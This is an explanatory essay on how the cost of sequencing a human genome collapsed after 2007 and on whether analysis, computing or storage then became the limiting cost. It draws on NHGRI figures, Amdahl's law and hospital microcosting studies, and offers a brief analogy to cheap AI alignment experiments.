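# What the collapse in genome sequencing costs suggests about cheap experiments in AI alignment research

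## How genome sequencing works and how its cost fell

Genome sequencing means working out the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. Sequencing one human genome cost about $7 million in October 2007 and less than $8,000 in January 2012. At its usual rate of improvement, computing power would have become only about four times cheaper over that period. Many geneticists came to think that their field was no longer limited by a shortage of data, but by the work of storing, analysing and interpreting it. Others have since disputed some or all of that account. A public body tracked the costs throughout, which helps make the episode useful for studying what happens to a science when one of its steps suddenly becomes cheap.

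### Letters, reads and coverage

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical bases, or letters: G, A, T and C. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which paid for much of the work described below, puts the length of one representative copy of the human genome at about 3 billion letters. A person carries two copies, one from each parent, or about 6 billion letters.

No machine can read a human genome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments and read those. The string of letters a machine produces for one fragment is called a read. On the most common machines, a read is 75 to 150 letters long.

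Each position needs to be read several times, partly because machines make mistakes. NHGRI's sequencing centres accept a letter as usable if its chance of being wrong is no more than one in a hundred. Repeated reads are also needed because a person inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and the copies can differ. If a person inherited an A from one parent and a G from the other at some position, thirty reads will show roughly fifteen of each. Machine errors will usually affect one read or none, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With only six reads, all six will come from the same parental copy about one time in thirty-two, and the laboratory will miss one of the letters. Coverage is the average number of times each position is read, and 30-fold is usual for a human genome. It is expensive, since 30-fold coverage of 3 billion letters means reading 90 billion.

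Sequencing a human genome is manageable today because laboratories can compare each new one with a reference genome, a standard human sequence. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that finished in 2003, produced that reference. NHGRI estimates that the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. (The familiar $2.7 billion figure is total US spending on the project, which also paid for work on other organisms, new technology and bioethics.) NHGRI also estimated that a second sequence of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003 with the methods then available, which means the cost fell at least tenfold before laboratories replaced their machines.

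### The steps of a project

A project begins with collecting samples. Researchers recruit volunteers, obtain their consent, draw blood and, if the study concerns a disease, record who has it.

Much of the work of sequencing happens before the machine starts. Illumina, whose machines came to dominate next-generation sequencing (NGS), describes the usual preparation in *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025). Staff cut the DNA into pieces, repair the ends, attach short stretches of known DNA, copy the fragments, and measure and check the result. This takes hours. On a new machine from the Swiss company Roche, preparation for the more accurate kind of run takes about nine hours and the run itself takes four, according to *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) on the industry blog omicsomics.

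Computers then carry out two steps. Read mapping finds where each read belongs on the reference genome. Geneticists usually call this alignment, but it is unrelated to AI alignment. Variant calling uses the mapped reads to identify variants, the places where the person's genome differs from the reference. The program has to distinguish real differences, like the fifteen Gs described above, from machine errors, like the single G.

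Everything after that is downstream analysis. Analysts annotate each variant with what geneticists know or predict about the gene it falls in. Someone then has to interpret the results, for instance by judging whether one variant among millions explains a child's illness. Interpretation differs from the earlier steps because there is often no reference to check the answer against.

### Why the machines of 2008 were cheaper

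Until late 2007, the sequencing centres that NHGRI funded used the method Frederick Sanger introduced in 1977, which handles every fragment separately. Technicians grow many copies of a fragment, usually in bacteria, and then copy it again in a test tube with some chemically altered letters mixed in. An altered letter stops the copying wherever it lands, so the tube ends up with copies of every possible length. An instrument sorts these by length through a thin glass capillary and detects the letter at the end of each, which gives the sequence. The reads are good and fairly long, at 500 to 600 letters. But a capillary yields only one read at a time, and a genome at the 6-fold coverage then in use takes more than 30 million reads. Doubling the output means roughly doubling the reactions, chemicals and handling.

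Second-generation machines removed that proportionality. In the most common design, the machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface and copies each one in place, forming clusters of identical molecules that give a signal bright enough for a camera. It then washes the whole surface with a mixture that adds one coloured letter to every cluster, photographs the surface, removes the colour and repeats. Each round of washing and photographing reads one more letter of every fragment, however many fragments there are.

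The new sequencing methods made each read far cheaper. Dividing NHGRI's cost per genome by the number of reads needed gives about 20 cents for a Sanger read in October 2007. The same calculation for around April 1, 2008, with reads of 75 to 150 letters, gives between a tenth and a quarter of a cent. The new reads were shorter and harder to place, and a genome needed many more of them, but they were so cheap that these drawbacks hardly mattered.

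Makers are still cutting costs in the same way. Element Biosciences announced a machine in 2026 whose glass slides each yield 5 billion reads. *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (omicsomics, 2026) attributes this yield to better optics and smaller, more closely packed clusters.

### The official cost curve

From 2001 NHGRI collected regular reports from its centres on what they spent and how much DNA they read. It turned these into a graph that has appeared in many lectures. The figures below come from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* by Wetterstrand, who runs the data collection, and LoTempio.

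| Date | Cost per million letters | Assumed coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292.39 | 6-fold | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $397.09 | 6-fold | $7,147,571 |
| January 2008 | $102.13 | 10-fold | $3,063,820 |
| April 2008 | $15.03 | 30-fold | $1,352,982 |
| January 2012 | $0.09 | 30-fold | $7,666 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 30-fold | $562 |

For comparison, NHGRI's graph includes a second line showing a hypothetical cost based on Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing power to double every two years. This cost halves every two years, so it falls by a factor of 2^(*t*/2) over *t* years. It would have fallen about 4-fold in the four and a quarter years from October 2007 to January 2012. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 930-fold over that period, equivalent to halving every five months. It fell 21-fold in the first year alone.

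After that, the cost of sequencing fell more slowly than Moore's law predicts. From January 2012 to May 2022 the cost of a genome fell about 14-fold, halving every two years and nine months, while Moore's law predicts a fall of about 36-fold. Over the whole period from 2007 to 2022 sequencing is still far ahead (about 12,700-fold against about 160-fold), but the entire lead comes from the first four years. The graph shown in lectures tends to obscure this slowdown, which is a reason to doubt that the flood of DNA data will overwhelm computers indefinitely.

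The later decline was also uneven. Between April 2012 and the end of 2014, the cost per genome fluctuated between about $4,000 and $6,600. NHGRI's fact sheet puts it just above $4,000 in the middle of 2015 and below $1,500 by the end of that year. Wetterstrand and LoTempio connect this second drop with the arrival of Illumina's new X Ten machine. Both sharp falls came with new machines, with little progress between them.

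### What the curve assumes and what it omits

Nobody paid most of the prices on the curve. NHGRI calculates the cost per genome from the cost per million letters, by the formula

cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage

where 3,000 is the size of the genome in millions of letters. For October 2007 that is $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or about $7.15 million. The letters themselves came from whatever the centres were reading at the time, which in the early years included the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin. Human DNA became the majority of the centres' output only in 2009. So the early points are estimates of what a human genome would have cost, had a centre chosen to read one.

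The assumed coverage has a large effect on the cost of a genome. When the centres changed machines, NHGRI raised it from 6-fold to 10-fold and then, within three months, to 30-fold, because shorter reads need more overlap. Between October 2007 and January 2012 the cost of a letter fell about 4,700-fold, while the cost of a genome fell about 930-fold. The genome figure is the right one for a hospital that wants a patient's genome. The letter figure is more appropriate for somebody who has to store and process the letters, since each genome now arrived as five times as many of them.

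The 30-fold figure also depends on having a reference genome, and NHGRI notes that a species without one would need more coverage. The quality of each sequenced letter is not quite constant along the cost curve, because there was no single accepted measure of accuracy for the new machines and the centres relied on the manufacturers' own scores.

NHGRI counts what it calls production costs. These are labour, administration, chemicals and other supplies, utilities, the sequencing machines themselves (spread over three years), the computing directly tied to producing the data, the submission of data to a public database, and overheads. The list of things it leaves out is longer than most users of the graph probably realise:

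- quality assessment and control
- the development of better sequencing technology
- the development of software, both for sequencing and for downstream analysis
- the management of individual projects
- informatics equipment
- all analysis beyond the initial processing, including assembly, read mapping, variant calling and interpretation

Sample collection appears on neither list, so the curve covers only one of the five steps in a project. This was a sensible choice for NHGRI, which needed a number for managing its centres that meant the same thing whether a centre was sequencing a honeybee or a tumour. Wetterstrand and LoTempio add that the categories stayed stable after the earliest phase of reporting, so a change in bookkeeping cannot explain the collapse of 2008. But the $562 figure excludes variant calling and interpretation, so it understates the cost of learning something from a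 genome, and the curve does not show whether the cost of those two steps fell, stayed the same or rose.

### Prices in late 2026

NHGRI's figures end in May 2022, so more recent figures have to come from sequencing companies. These companies announce prices, which NHGRI warns may be higher or lower than the actual cost of sequencing, and each company decides what its price includes.

The lowest price comes from Ultima Genomics, another Californian maker. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome" on 20 October, after an $80 one in Ultima Genomics (2025) and a $100 one in Ultima Genomics (2024). The company based the $100 figure on a price of $2,000 for a wafer, the disc that holds the fragments, and the chemicals to read up to 2.4 trillion letters on it. The $60 figure presumably has the same basis, though the announcement's headline does not confirm this. If so, it covers only the supplies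 for a run, not the machine. *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (omicsomics, 2026) lists the current models at $850,000 and $1.25 million.

Element Biosciences (2026) offers a $100 genome on a $689,000 machine that is due to start shipping in the second half of the year. Roche, which launched its machine in June, charges $2,400 a run. By its own calculation, that is $150 for each of sixteen genomes, assuming the laboratory uses each sensor chip twenty times. PacBio (2026) has a list price of $345 a genome for longer reads, which are easier to place in repetitive regions.

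Element's numbers allow a rough estimate of the machine's cost per genome, which a price for supplies leaves out. A run takes 36 hours and yields 3 trillion letters, or about 33 genomes at 30-fold coverage. A laboratory that completes four runs a week for three years will read about 20,000 genomes, and the machine adds about $33 to the cost of each. If the laboratory has only enough samples for one run a week, the machine adds about $134 per genome, which is more than the supplies cost. Neither figure includes staff or a building. The NHGRI figure of $562 includes the machine, staff and building, so comparing it with the $60 price for supplies does not show that sequencing has become nine times cheaper since 2022. Sequencing has certainly become cheaper, but the announcements do not include enough information to calculate by how much.

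Illumina's newest product looks expensive beside the others at $395 a genome, but Illumina (2026) states that the price includes all supplies and analysis, at 30-fold coverage or better. Analysis here appears to mean the company's software for read mapping and variant calling, and it does not include a doctor's interpretation of the result. The product also recovers information about distant parts of the genome that ordinary short reads miss, so the extra money buys more than computing. For ordinary sequencing, Illumina gave a price of around $200 in 2025. In the same article, it said it had stopped competing on the cost per letter of DNA and would now aim for the lowest end-to-end cost, because customers found the work from sample preparation to data analysis too complicated and too slow. Illumina is in a position to know, so this is some evidence that the bottleneck has moved away from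 sequencing itself. However, its rivals charge less per letter, so we would expect it to emphasize other costs anyway.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models. AI research agents, which plan, code, run and write up experiments with little human help, are beginning to make those experiments cheap. Little published work seems to compare this with the fall in genome sequencing costs, and the similarity may be superficial. But both cases raise the question of which step limits research once experiments are cheap.

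## The case that analysis became the main cost

Around 2010 several prominent geneticists argued that most of the money spent on a genome would soon go on analysing it. NHGRI's figures could not settle the question because they exclude variant calling and interpretation, so the argument at first relied on a few striking cases and some large round numbers. Itemised accounts from hospitals came years later and show a rather different split of costs.

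### The warnings of 2010 and 2011

Elaine Mardis, who helped to run the genome centre at Washington University in St. Louis, put the claim in its best-known form in 2010. She had just helped to organise a meeting on personal genomes, where speakers described patients whose genomes had revealed the cause of their illness. Every speaker stressed how quickly the machines now produced data, but also listed the many colleagues needed to interpret it, including molecular and computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, specialist physicians, research nurses, genetic counsellors and computing staff. They had annotated the variants, identified the one that mattered, confirmed it with a separate test and explained the result to the doctor and the patient. Mardis doubted that hospitals could assemble such a "dream team" for every case, and she did not expect its cost to fall along with the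 price of sequencing.

Mardis's title set a $1,000 genome beside a $100,000 analysis, and Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) were still repeating the phrase nine years later in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*. But Mardis did not calculate the $100,000. Her article gives no salaries, hours or number of cases, so the figure is best read as a vivid way of making her point. She also did not think the problem was permanent, and called for a more accurate reference genome, more laboratory work on what genes do, better training for doctors, and software reliable enough to make the first pass through a patient's variants.

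Other people's estimates were just as rough. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) quotes the cancer researcher John McPherson, who feared a $20,000 bill for analysis, and Bruce Korf, president of the American College of Medical Genetics, who spoke of a $1,000,000 interpretation, fifty times as much. Some of the hidden costs had little to do with interpretation. David Dooling, a colleague of Mardis's at Washington University, estimated that a "$10,000 genome" cost about $30,000 after adding sample preparation, wear on the machines, staff, computing, validation and management.

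In November 2011 David Haussler, who directed a centre for biomolecular science at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told the *New York Times* that data handling was "now the bottleneck" and that analysing a genome cost more than sequencing it. *DNA Sequencing Caught in Deluge of Data* (Pollack, 2011) gives the example of Virginia Armbrust's laboratory, which needed weeks to sequence the microbes in two samples of seawater and then nearly two years to analyse the results. Jay Flatley, the chief executive of Illumina, did not think information handling was a bottleneck or that it was putting customers off buying his machines. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was also well placed to notice if customers were holding back.

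Haussler made two separate claims, one about data handling and one about analysis. Data handling means moving, storing and processing files, which computers do. Analysis also includes the judgement of Mardis's specialists. The costs of handling and analysis can fall at quite different rates, so it matters how much each cost.

### One genome in 2011

Andrea Sboner, Mark Gerstein and colleagues at Yale tried to separate them in 2011. They priced one human genome at 30-fold coverage on a leading Illumina machine of the day, and assumed the laboratory would rent its computers from Amazon.

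| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the sample | from about $100 | hours to days |
| Preparing and sequencing the DNA | about $6,500 | 11 to 12 days |
| Mapping the reads and storing the data | about $40 | half a day |
| Variant calling | under $75 | about two days |
| Downstream analysis | over $100,000 | months |

The computing steps of mapping, storage and variant calling together cost less than 2% as much as sequencing. That figure covers only machine time and ten days of storage. The Yale group did not put a price on the time scientists spend choosing programs, installing them, adjusting their settings and getting one program to read another's files. It warned that this time is unpredictable and sometimes exceeds the time the programs take to run.

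The last row of the table largely determines the total, and it is the least certain. Sboner and colleagues thought that the cost of people was hardly quantifiable at the time, and they did not break the $100,000 down. They gave the same figure, and the same "months", for an experiment that measures how active each gene is, even though it cost half as much to sequence and produced about a tenth as much data. It is therefore unlikely that anyone counted the hours for both. A hundred thousand dollars was very roughly the cost of employing one scientist for a year, or four for three months, so the figure probably represents a small team working for about three months.

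The tasks Sboner and colleagues had in mind fit this reading. Some were pure research, such as looking for traces of natural selection or comparing a genome with the Neanderthal genome, and others were medical. To link a variant to a disease, a team first has to make sure the variant is real, estimate its effect on the body, and then work out whether that effect explains the symptoms. Sboner and colleagues believed that none of these steps could be automated, and that confirming an answer in animals or cell cultures could take weeks or months.

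### Amdahl's law

If the Yale figures are right, making sequencing cheaper still would hardly have mattered. The reasoning behind this is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only where its work can be split between them. The law applies equally well to money. Suppose one step accounts for a share *p* of the total cost, and somebody makes that step *s* times cheaper. The step now costs *p*/*s* of the old total, and everything else still costs 1 − *p*. The total therefore falls by a factor of

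1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the total can never fall by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). If a step accounts for half the cost, even making it free only halves the total.

The items in the Yale table add up to about $106,700, of which sequencing is 6%. Making sequencing ten times cheaper would therefore save only 5.5% of the total.

NHGRI put the cost of sequencing a genome at $95.3 million in September 2001. If analysis also cost $100,000 then, sequencing was 99.9% of the total, and free sequencing would have cut the total about 950-fold. At the roughly $200 that Illumina quoted in 2025, sequencing would be only 0.2% of the total if analysis still cost $100,000. On that assumption, the combined cost fell almost 900-fold between 2001 and 2011, and by only another 6% over the next fourteen years.

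But there is no reason to fix the cost of analysis at $100,000. With sequencing at $6,500, McPherson's $20,000 figure for analysis makes sequencing 25% of the total, while Korf's $1,000,000 figure makes it 0.6%. The formula is exact, but its result depends mostly on the cost of analysis, which nobody had measured.

The cost of analysis can also fall. *GeneTerpret* introduces a program for ranking and interpreting variants, and reports a trial in which four genome scientists each worked through at least twenty families. A family took them 3 to 10 hours on average by hand and 15 to 20 minutes with the program. The developers ran the trial themselves, and these times don't show whether the scientists reached the right answer. Still, if software cut the $100,000 analysis cost tenfold while sequencing stayed at $6,500, sequencing would rise from 6% of the total to 39%, and it would be worth making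 cheaper again.

Amdahl's law also assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others, which is not quite true in genomics. Schwarze and colleagues sequenced the parents of patients with rare diseases whenever they could, because analysts can discard many of a patient's variants if a healthy parent also carries them. In their experience this shortened the analysis and led to more diagnoses. A laboratory that does this spends more on sequencing to spend less on analysts' time, and it will do so more readily as sequencing gets cheaper.

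### Research and routine testing

In 2012 a blogger at ddgenome disputed the large figures. The blogger accepted that a research group could spend $100,000 or even $1 million analysing one genome, but thought it "preposterous" to expect a clinic to do so. Researchers who study a cancer genome want to learn something new about cancer, and that work has no natural end point. A clinic only wants to know whether the genome contains anything that would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In 2012 there were dozens or perhaps hundreds of such findings, and the blogger thought checking a genome for them should cost no more than $100.

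The blogger put sequencing at $5,000 and analysis at $100, which made sequencing 98% of the total. On this view, the way to bring a clinical genome under $1,000 was to get sequencing below $900. Only a year earlier, the Yale group had put sequencing's share at 6%. The two disagreed mainly about what counts as analysing a genome.

The objection also helps to explain why the patients at Mardis's meeting had needed so many experts. They were among the first people anyone had tried to diagnose in this way, and each case was partly a research project. Once researchers have shown that damage to a certain gene causes a certain syndrome, a laboratory that sees another patient with the syndrome can look the gene up. If the original discovery costs $100,000 and helps to diagnose a thousand later patients, its cost is $100 per patient. A research cost that looks ruinous when charged to a single genome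 may be modest when spread across all the patients who benefit.

The blogger's case has two weak points. The $100 was a guess, just like the $100,000. And many patients have no variant that anyone recognises, so the clinic must either send them home without an answer or begin the open-ended work that the blogger wanted to leave out.

### What hospitals spent

Health economists check such claims by microcosting, which means listing everything a test uses, from chemicals to staff time, and pricing each item. Schwarze and colleagues did this at a National Health Service laboratory in Oxford that handled about 400 samples a year, using data from 2016 and 2017. A rare-disease case, usually a patient and both parents, cost £7,050. A cancer case, which needs one genome from the tumour and one from healthy tissue, cost £6,841.

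Abbott, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing the sequence?*, costed the same kind of family test in Scotland at 2018 prices. The table shows the main shares of the cost in both countries. For Oxford, expert interpretation means the pay of the staff who analysed and reported each case, and computing means software, computers and archiving. For Scotland, expert interpretation also includes laboratory checks on suspicious variants and the specialists' meeting to discuss the findings.

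| Test | Cost per case | Sequencing | Computing and storage | Expert interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarze and colleagues, family of three | £7,050 | 79% | 3% | 10% |
| Schwarze and colleagues, cancer patient | £6,841 | 76% | 5% | 12% |
| Abbott and colleagues, family of three | £6,625 | 46% | 34% | 10% |

Sequencing was the largest item in every case. By Amdahl's law, free sequencing would have made the Oxford family test nearly five times cheaper and the Scottish one nearly twice as cheap, but would have saved almost nothing on the Yale figures. The experts' share was about a tenth in both places, even though the two systems divided the rest of the work quite differently.

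Analysis also cost far less than $100,000. In Oxford, analysis and reporting for a family of three cost £677, or about $830 at the exchange rate Schwarze and colleagues used. That is eight times what the blogger allowed, or nearly three times per genome, but less than a hundredth of Mardis's figure. Oxford was not unusually cheap. McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, searched the literature from July 2016 to May 2024 and found seven detailed microcosting studies of human DNA. The highest cost for a single whole genome, including interpretation, was £4,423 in 2024 money, for the Oxford cancer cases.

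The staff hours are modest for the reason the blogger gave. In Oxford a clinical scientist spent about 12 hours analysing a family and about 15 hours on a cancer patient, and looked mainly at genes that doctors already associated with the condition. In Scotland, filtering left about four variants per family to judge by hand. *High-frequency actionable pathogenic exome variants in an average-risk cohort* gives an estimate of nearly an hour for an expert to assess one variant, so four would take half a day. Abbott and colleagues also included the cost of the dream team. They assumed that half of the families needed a meeting of specialists, at 5 to 20 minutes per case, which added £68 per family, or 1% of the total.

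### What the hospital accounts leave out

Defenders of the original claim can reply that these accounts omit the expensive part. When the Oxford laboratory found no variant in the known genes, its scientists searched the rest of the genome, and the £7,050 does not include that work. Including it raised the cost by 8% for the cases that Schwarze and colleagues called standard and intermediate. They gave no figure for the most difficult cases, some of which need laboratory experiments to prove that a variant does harm. Those cases are the most like the ones Mardis described, and £7,050 may be a poor estimate of their cost.

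Cost studies also tend to undercount analysis. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, complained that published cost breakdowns usually left out bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data) or included only its first stages. *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology*, a later review of costing studies of cancer tests, found that those studies often omitted the same costs or included them in vague overheads. This criticism is fair for much of the literature, but it matters less for the seven studies that McElwee and colleagues examined, all of which counted both bioinformatics and clinical interpretation.

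The hospital figures are also getting old. The most recent whole-genome costs that McElwee and colleagues found dated from 2019, and sequencing has become much cheaper since. Three genomes at Illumina's $200 would cost $600, against about $830 for analysing and reporting a family at the Oxford rates. Sequencing would then be about 42% of those two costs combined, less than analysis and reporting. This rough estimate mixes an American list price from 2025 with British salaries from 2016 and assumes that analysts have become no faster, so it shows only that analysis has plausibly become the larger cost. Schwarze and colleagues expected the share of analysis and reporting to rise for a while as chemicals became cheaper.

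Tests that read less DNA also show what happens to costs when sequencing is a smaller part of the job. An exome test reads only the 1% to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. *Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability* gives French figures of 51% of the cost for labour and 27% for supplies. *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine* gives 35% for personnel and 34% for supplies in a Norwegian test of selected genes in tumours. So the share of labour rises as the DNA becomes cheaper to read, as Mardis predicted, but much of that labour is at the laboratory bench. The most expensive step in Norway was preparing the DNA for the machine, and software and data storage made up only 1% of the cost.

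In the newest accounts, analysis had still not become the main cost of sequencing whole tumour genomes. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of a test at Heidelberg University Hospital that reads the patient's tumour at 100-fold coverage and healthy tissue at 30-fold, and also measures gene activity. At 2,000 patients a year, the test costs €3,455 per patient. Supplies make up 71% of that, including €2,060 for the glass slide on which the machine reads the DNA. The biologists who interpret the variants cost €61 per patient if the hospital pays only for the minutes they spend on each case. At 300 patients a year, with enough staff to cover holidays and illness, they cost €276 per patient, but the whole test costs €7,611.

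Sequencing remains expensive in Heidelberg for two reasons. First, a tumour needs more coverage than healthy tissue, because a mutation present in only some of the cells is easy to miss. Altbürger and colleagues treat 100-fold coverage as the minimum for finding a tumour's variants reliably. Second, preserved tumour tissue yields damaged DNA, and less than half of what the machine reads counts towards coverage. The accounts exclude the tumour board, the meeting at which doctors from several specialties decide on treatment, so expert work makes up a somewhat larger share of the cost than the figures show. The board is perhaps the closest thing in modern practice to the team Mardis had in mind.

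The hospital accounts differ most on data handling, the bottleneck Haussler identified. Computing and storage made up 3% of the cost of a family test in Oxford and 34% in Scotland. One reason is that they stored different amounts of data. The Oxford laboratory budgeted for storing only the list of variants, at 0.4 gigabytes a person, for five years. Scotland paid Genomics England, the government-owned company that ran the national sequencing project, £540 to store each family's data indefinitely and £1,684 to analyse it. Abbott and colleagues attributed the high charges partly to the expense of building a computing system from scratch, and they expected whole-genome testing to become cheaper once the health service offered it on a large scale.

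## The case that the computing shortage was temporary

People who expected computing to hold genomics back were mostly comparing growth rates. Stein (2010), in *The case for cloud computing in genome informatics*, reported that until the late 2000s the amount of DNA that could be sequenced per dollar grew slightly more slowly than computing and storage capacity. A laboratory with a constant sequencing budget could therefore expect to store its data without spending more on disks. Second-generation machines then cut sequencing costs much faster than disks improved. Stein put the doubling time of disk capacity at about a year. With the same sequencing budget, a laboratory would have produced about 4,700 times as much data in January 2012 as in October 2007. Disks would have become only about 19 times cheaper, so its storage bill would have risen almost 250-fold.

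Some institutions were already struggling. The Tech's *DNA sequencing bottlenecked in a deluge of data* (2011), a reprint of the *New York Times* story that quoted Haussler, describes the Chinese institute BGI, whose 167 machines produced the equivalent of 2,000 human genomes a day. Sending results over the internet would often have taken weeks, so BGI sent disks by FedEx. The Sequence Read Archive, the main American public store of raw reads, nearly closed. The US National Library of Medicine's notice *NCBI To Discontinue Sequence Read Archive and Peptidome* (2011) attributed the closure to budget constraints and said the archive would stop taking data in a year. One scientist interviewed for *Closure of the NCBI SRA and implications for the long-term future* (2011) had heard speculation that the notice was brinkmanship. Another thought that funders might have to start paying for storage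 as well as sequencing.

### The forecast for 2025

Stephens, Lee and colleagues made the best-known projection in "Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?" (2015). They estimated that the world's sequencing machines could read at least 35 petabases a year (a petabase is 10¹⁵ letters), and that output had been doubling about every seven months. If this continued, output would approach a zettabase, or a million petabases, a year by 2025. They thought that between 100 million and 2 billion people might have had their genomes sequenced by then, which would take 2 to 40 exabytes of storage. To identify the variants in 2 billion genomes in one year on 100,000 processors, programs would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than those of 2015.

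They also gave two slower scenarios, in which output doubled every 12 months (Illumina's estimate) or every 18 months (their figure for Moore's law). According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, other computing experts found the comparison with YouTube and Twitter "a little glib" but agreed that the demands would be enormous.

The public archives are now far smaller than any of these growth rates would suggest. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Nucleotide Archive, which exchanges data with its American and Japanese counterparts, held 108 petabases in January 2025. The American archive held about 3.6 petabases when Stephens and colleagues wrote, nine and a half years earlier. The table shows how large 3.6 petabases would have grown by January 2025 at each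 of their growth rates.

| Doubling time | Archive size in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about 290,000 petabases |
| 12 months | about 2,600 petabases |
| 18 months | about 290 petabases |
| Actual (about 23 months on average) | 108 petabases |

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the forecast was for everything the world sequences, and most of that never reaches a public archive. Total storage is another check. Europe's archives held about 123 petabytes after the deposits of 2024, over 90% of it genomic, according to *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*. *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center* gives 83 petabytes for China's main sequence archives in August 2025. Together they hold about a tenth of the lowest forecast, which covered human genomes alone. Hospitals, companies and national projects hold a great deal more. But UK Biobank,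 one of the largest national projects, has sequenced about half a million people, and 200 projects of that size would be needed to reach the low end of the forecast.

Growth has also slowed. Karasikov and colleagues estimate that the European archive now takes about 45 months to double. Europe's archives received over 16 petabytes in 2024, which added only about 15% to what they already had.

The computing shortage ended because supply grew and demand fell short of forecasts. After January 2012, sequencing costs fell more slowly than computing costs would under Moore's law. Over the next decade, a laboratory with a constant sequencing budget would therefore have needed less and less money for processing, even without better software. The forecasters were right about 2007 to 2012 but wrong to assume that this exceptional period would continue.

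### Finding where a read belongs

The programs did improve, and read mapping improved the most. The classic methods, published in 1970 and 1981, compare two sequences by filling in a grid, with one sequence along the top and the other down the side. Each square holds the best score for matching the letters up to that point, allowing for mismatches and gaps. These methods are guaranteed to find the best match, but the work is proportional to the product of the two lengths. Placing one 150-letter read on a reference genome of 3 billion letters means filling 450 billion squares. Sequencing a genome at 30-fold coverage produces about 600 million such reads, and a processor that filled a billion squares a second would take more than 8,000 years to place them all.

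Newer programs avoid almost all of this work by using an index, much as a reader looks up a word at the back of a book instead of reading every page:

1. The program goes through the reference genome once and records where each short string of letters occurs.
2. It takes a short piece of a read, called a seed, and looks up the places where that piece occurs.
3. It compares the whole read with the reference only at those places, and keeps the best match.

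Building the index takes time, but a laboratory can reuse it for every later genome. Muir and colleagues found that the programs that took longest to build the index, such as BWA and Bowtie, tended to place each read fastest, which suits them to large projects.

Muir and colleagues timed mapping programs from four decades on the same test, a million simulated reads of 75 letters each, from the human genome and from yeast. Running times had fallen at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Because every program had the same job, most of this gain presumably came from better methods and added to the gain from faster processors. Koomey wrote in 2011, in *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, that clever algorithms can cut the cost of a computation faster than hardware alone. But if methods and processors each doubled in speed every two years, computing would have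 become only about 19 times faster between October 2007 and January 2012. Even with better programs, it could not have kept up with sequencing if the price of sequencing had gone on falling as fast as it did in those years.

A program that checks only the places its seeds point to is faster but can miss the best match. Muir and colleagues did not compare the programs' accuracy.

### Storing the files

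Two people's genomes are almost identical, so most reads match the reference exactly. The CRAM file format therefore stores each read's position on the reference and any letters that differ, rather than all 150 letters. In 2011 geneticists hoped this approach would shrink files 10- to 30-fold. Muir and colleagues put the reduction at about 30% if the file must keep all the data.

The saving is small because most of the file is taken up by quality scores, which the machine attaches to each letter to estimate the chance that the letter is wrong. NIH's *Council of Councils Working Group on Sequence Read Archive Data Report* (2020) found that these scores took up 60% to 70% of the archive's standard files. They compress badly because there are 63 to 94 possible scores but only four possible letters, and there is no reference to compare the scores with. If the scores take up two thirds of a file,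 even removing the letters completely would save only a third.

Rounding the scores into a few groups would save much more, but researchers had not agreed on how much detail they could do without. The working group proposed keeping one copy with scores and one without, and moving the less popular half of the copies with scores to cheaper "cold" storage, where a user may wait up to 48 hours for a file. Deleting old data was less attractive because about half of the records that users requested over three years had last been opened in the final six months, and the rest were spread over the years before.

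### The cost of processing one genome

The 2011 Yale estimate was that mapping, storage and variant calling would cost up to $115 and take about two and a half days per genome. Lockwood's January 2014 blog post, *The $1000 Genome*, reports measurements from a 438-genome project he helped run. Each genome took 518 core-hours for mapping and about 200 for variant calling (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). Together, the two steps cost $35 to $80 per genome and would take about 45 hours on a 16-core computer.

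Lockwood still feared that computing capacity would now limit discovery. Illumina had just announced a $10 million set of machines that could read 340 genomes a week, and keeping up with it would take about 1,450 cores running day and night. But he priced a suitable cluster at about $450,000, less than 5% of what the sequencing machines cost, which suggests the problem was milder than he feared. He was right, however, that real projects need computing unevenly, as his own had needed more than 5,000 cores at its busiest.

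Laboratories that need a lot of computing for a short time can rent thousands of cores for a day. Standard methods helped too, as the Broad Institute, a genome centre in Massachusetts, published recommended steps for GATK, its widely used variant-calling software, so laboratories no longer had to design their own. By the late 2010s, the Broad put the cost of running its version of these steps on rented computers at about $5 a genome.

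Specialised chips have cut the time further. Illumina's DRAGEN system uses chips that engineers can rewire for a single task, and Nvidia's Parabricks uses graphics processors. Both companies advertise going from reads to variants in under an hour, and outside groups have recorded similar times for DRAGEN. Independent measurements of cost are rarer. The software licence can cost more than the electricity and hardware, so the price a hospital pays may have fallen less than the computing time.

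### Genome in a Bottle

None of this is much use if the list of variants is wrong, and in the early 2010s different programs often produced noticeably different lists from the same reads. Genome in a Bottle, a project led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was set up to provide a sample with a known correct list of variants, called a truth set.

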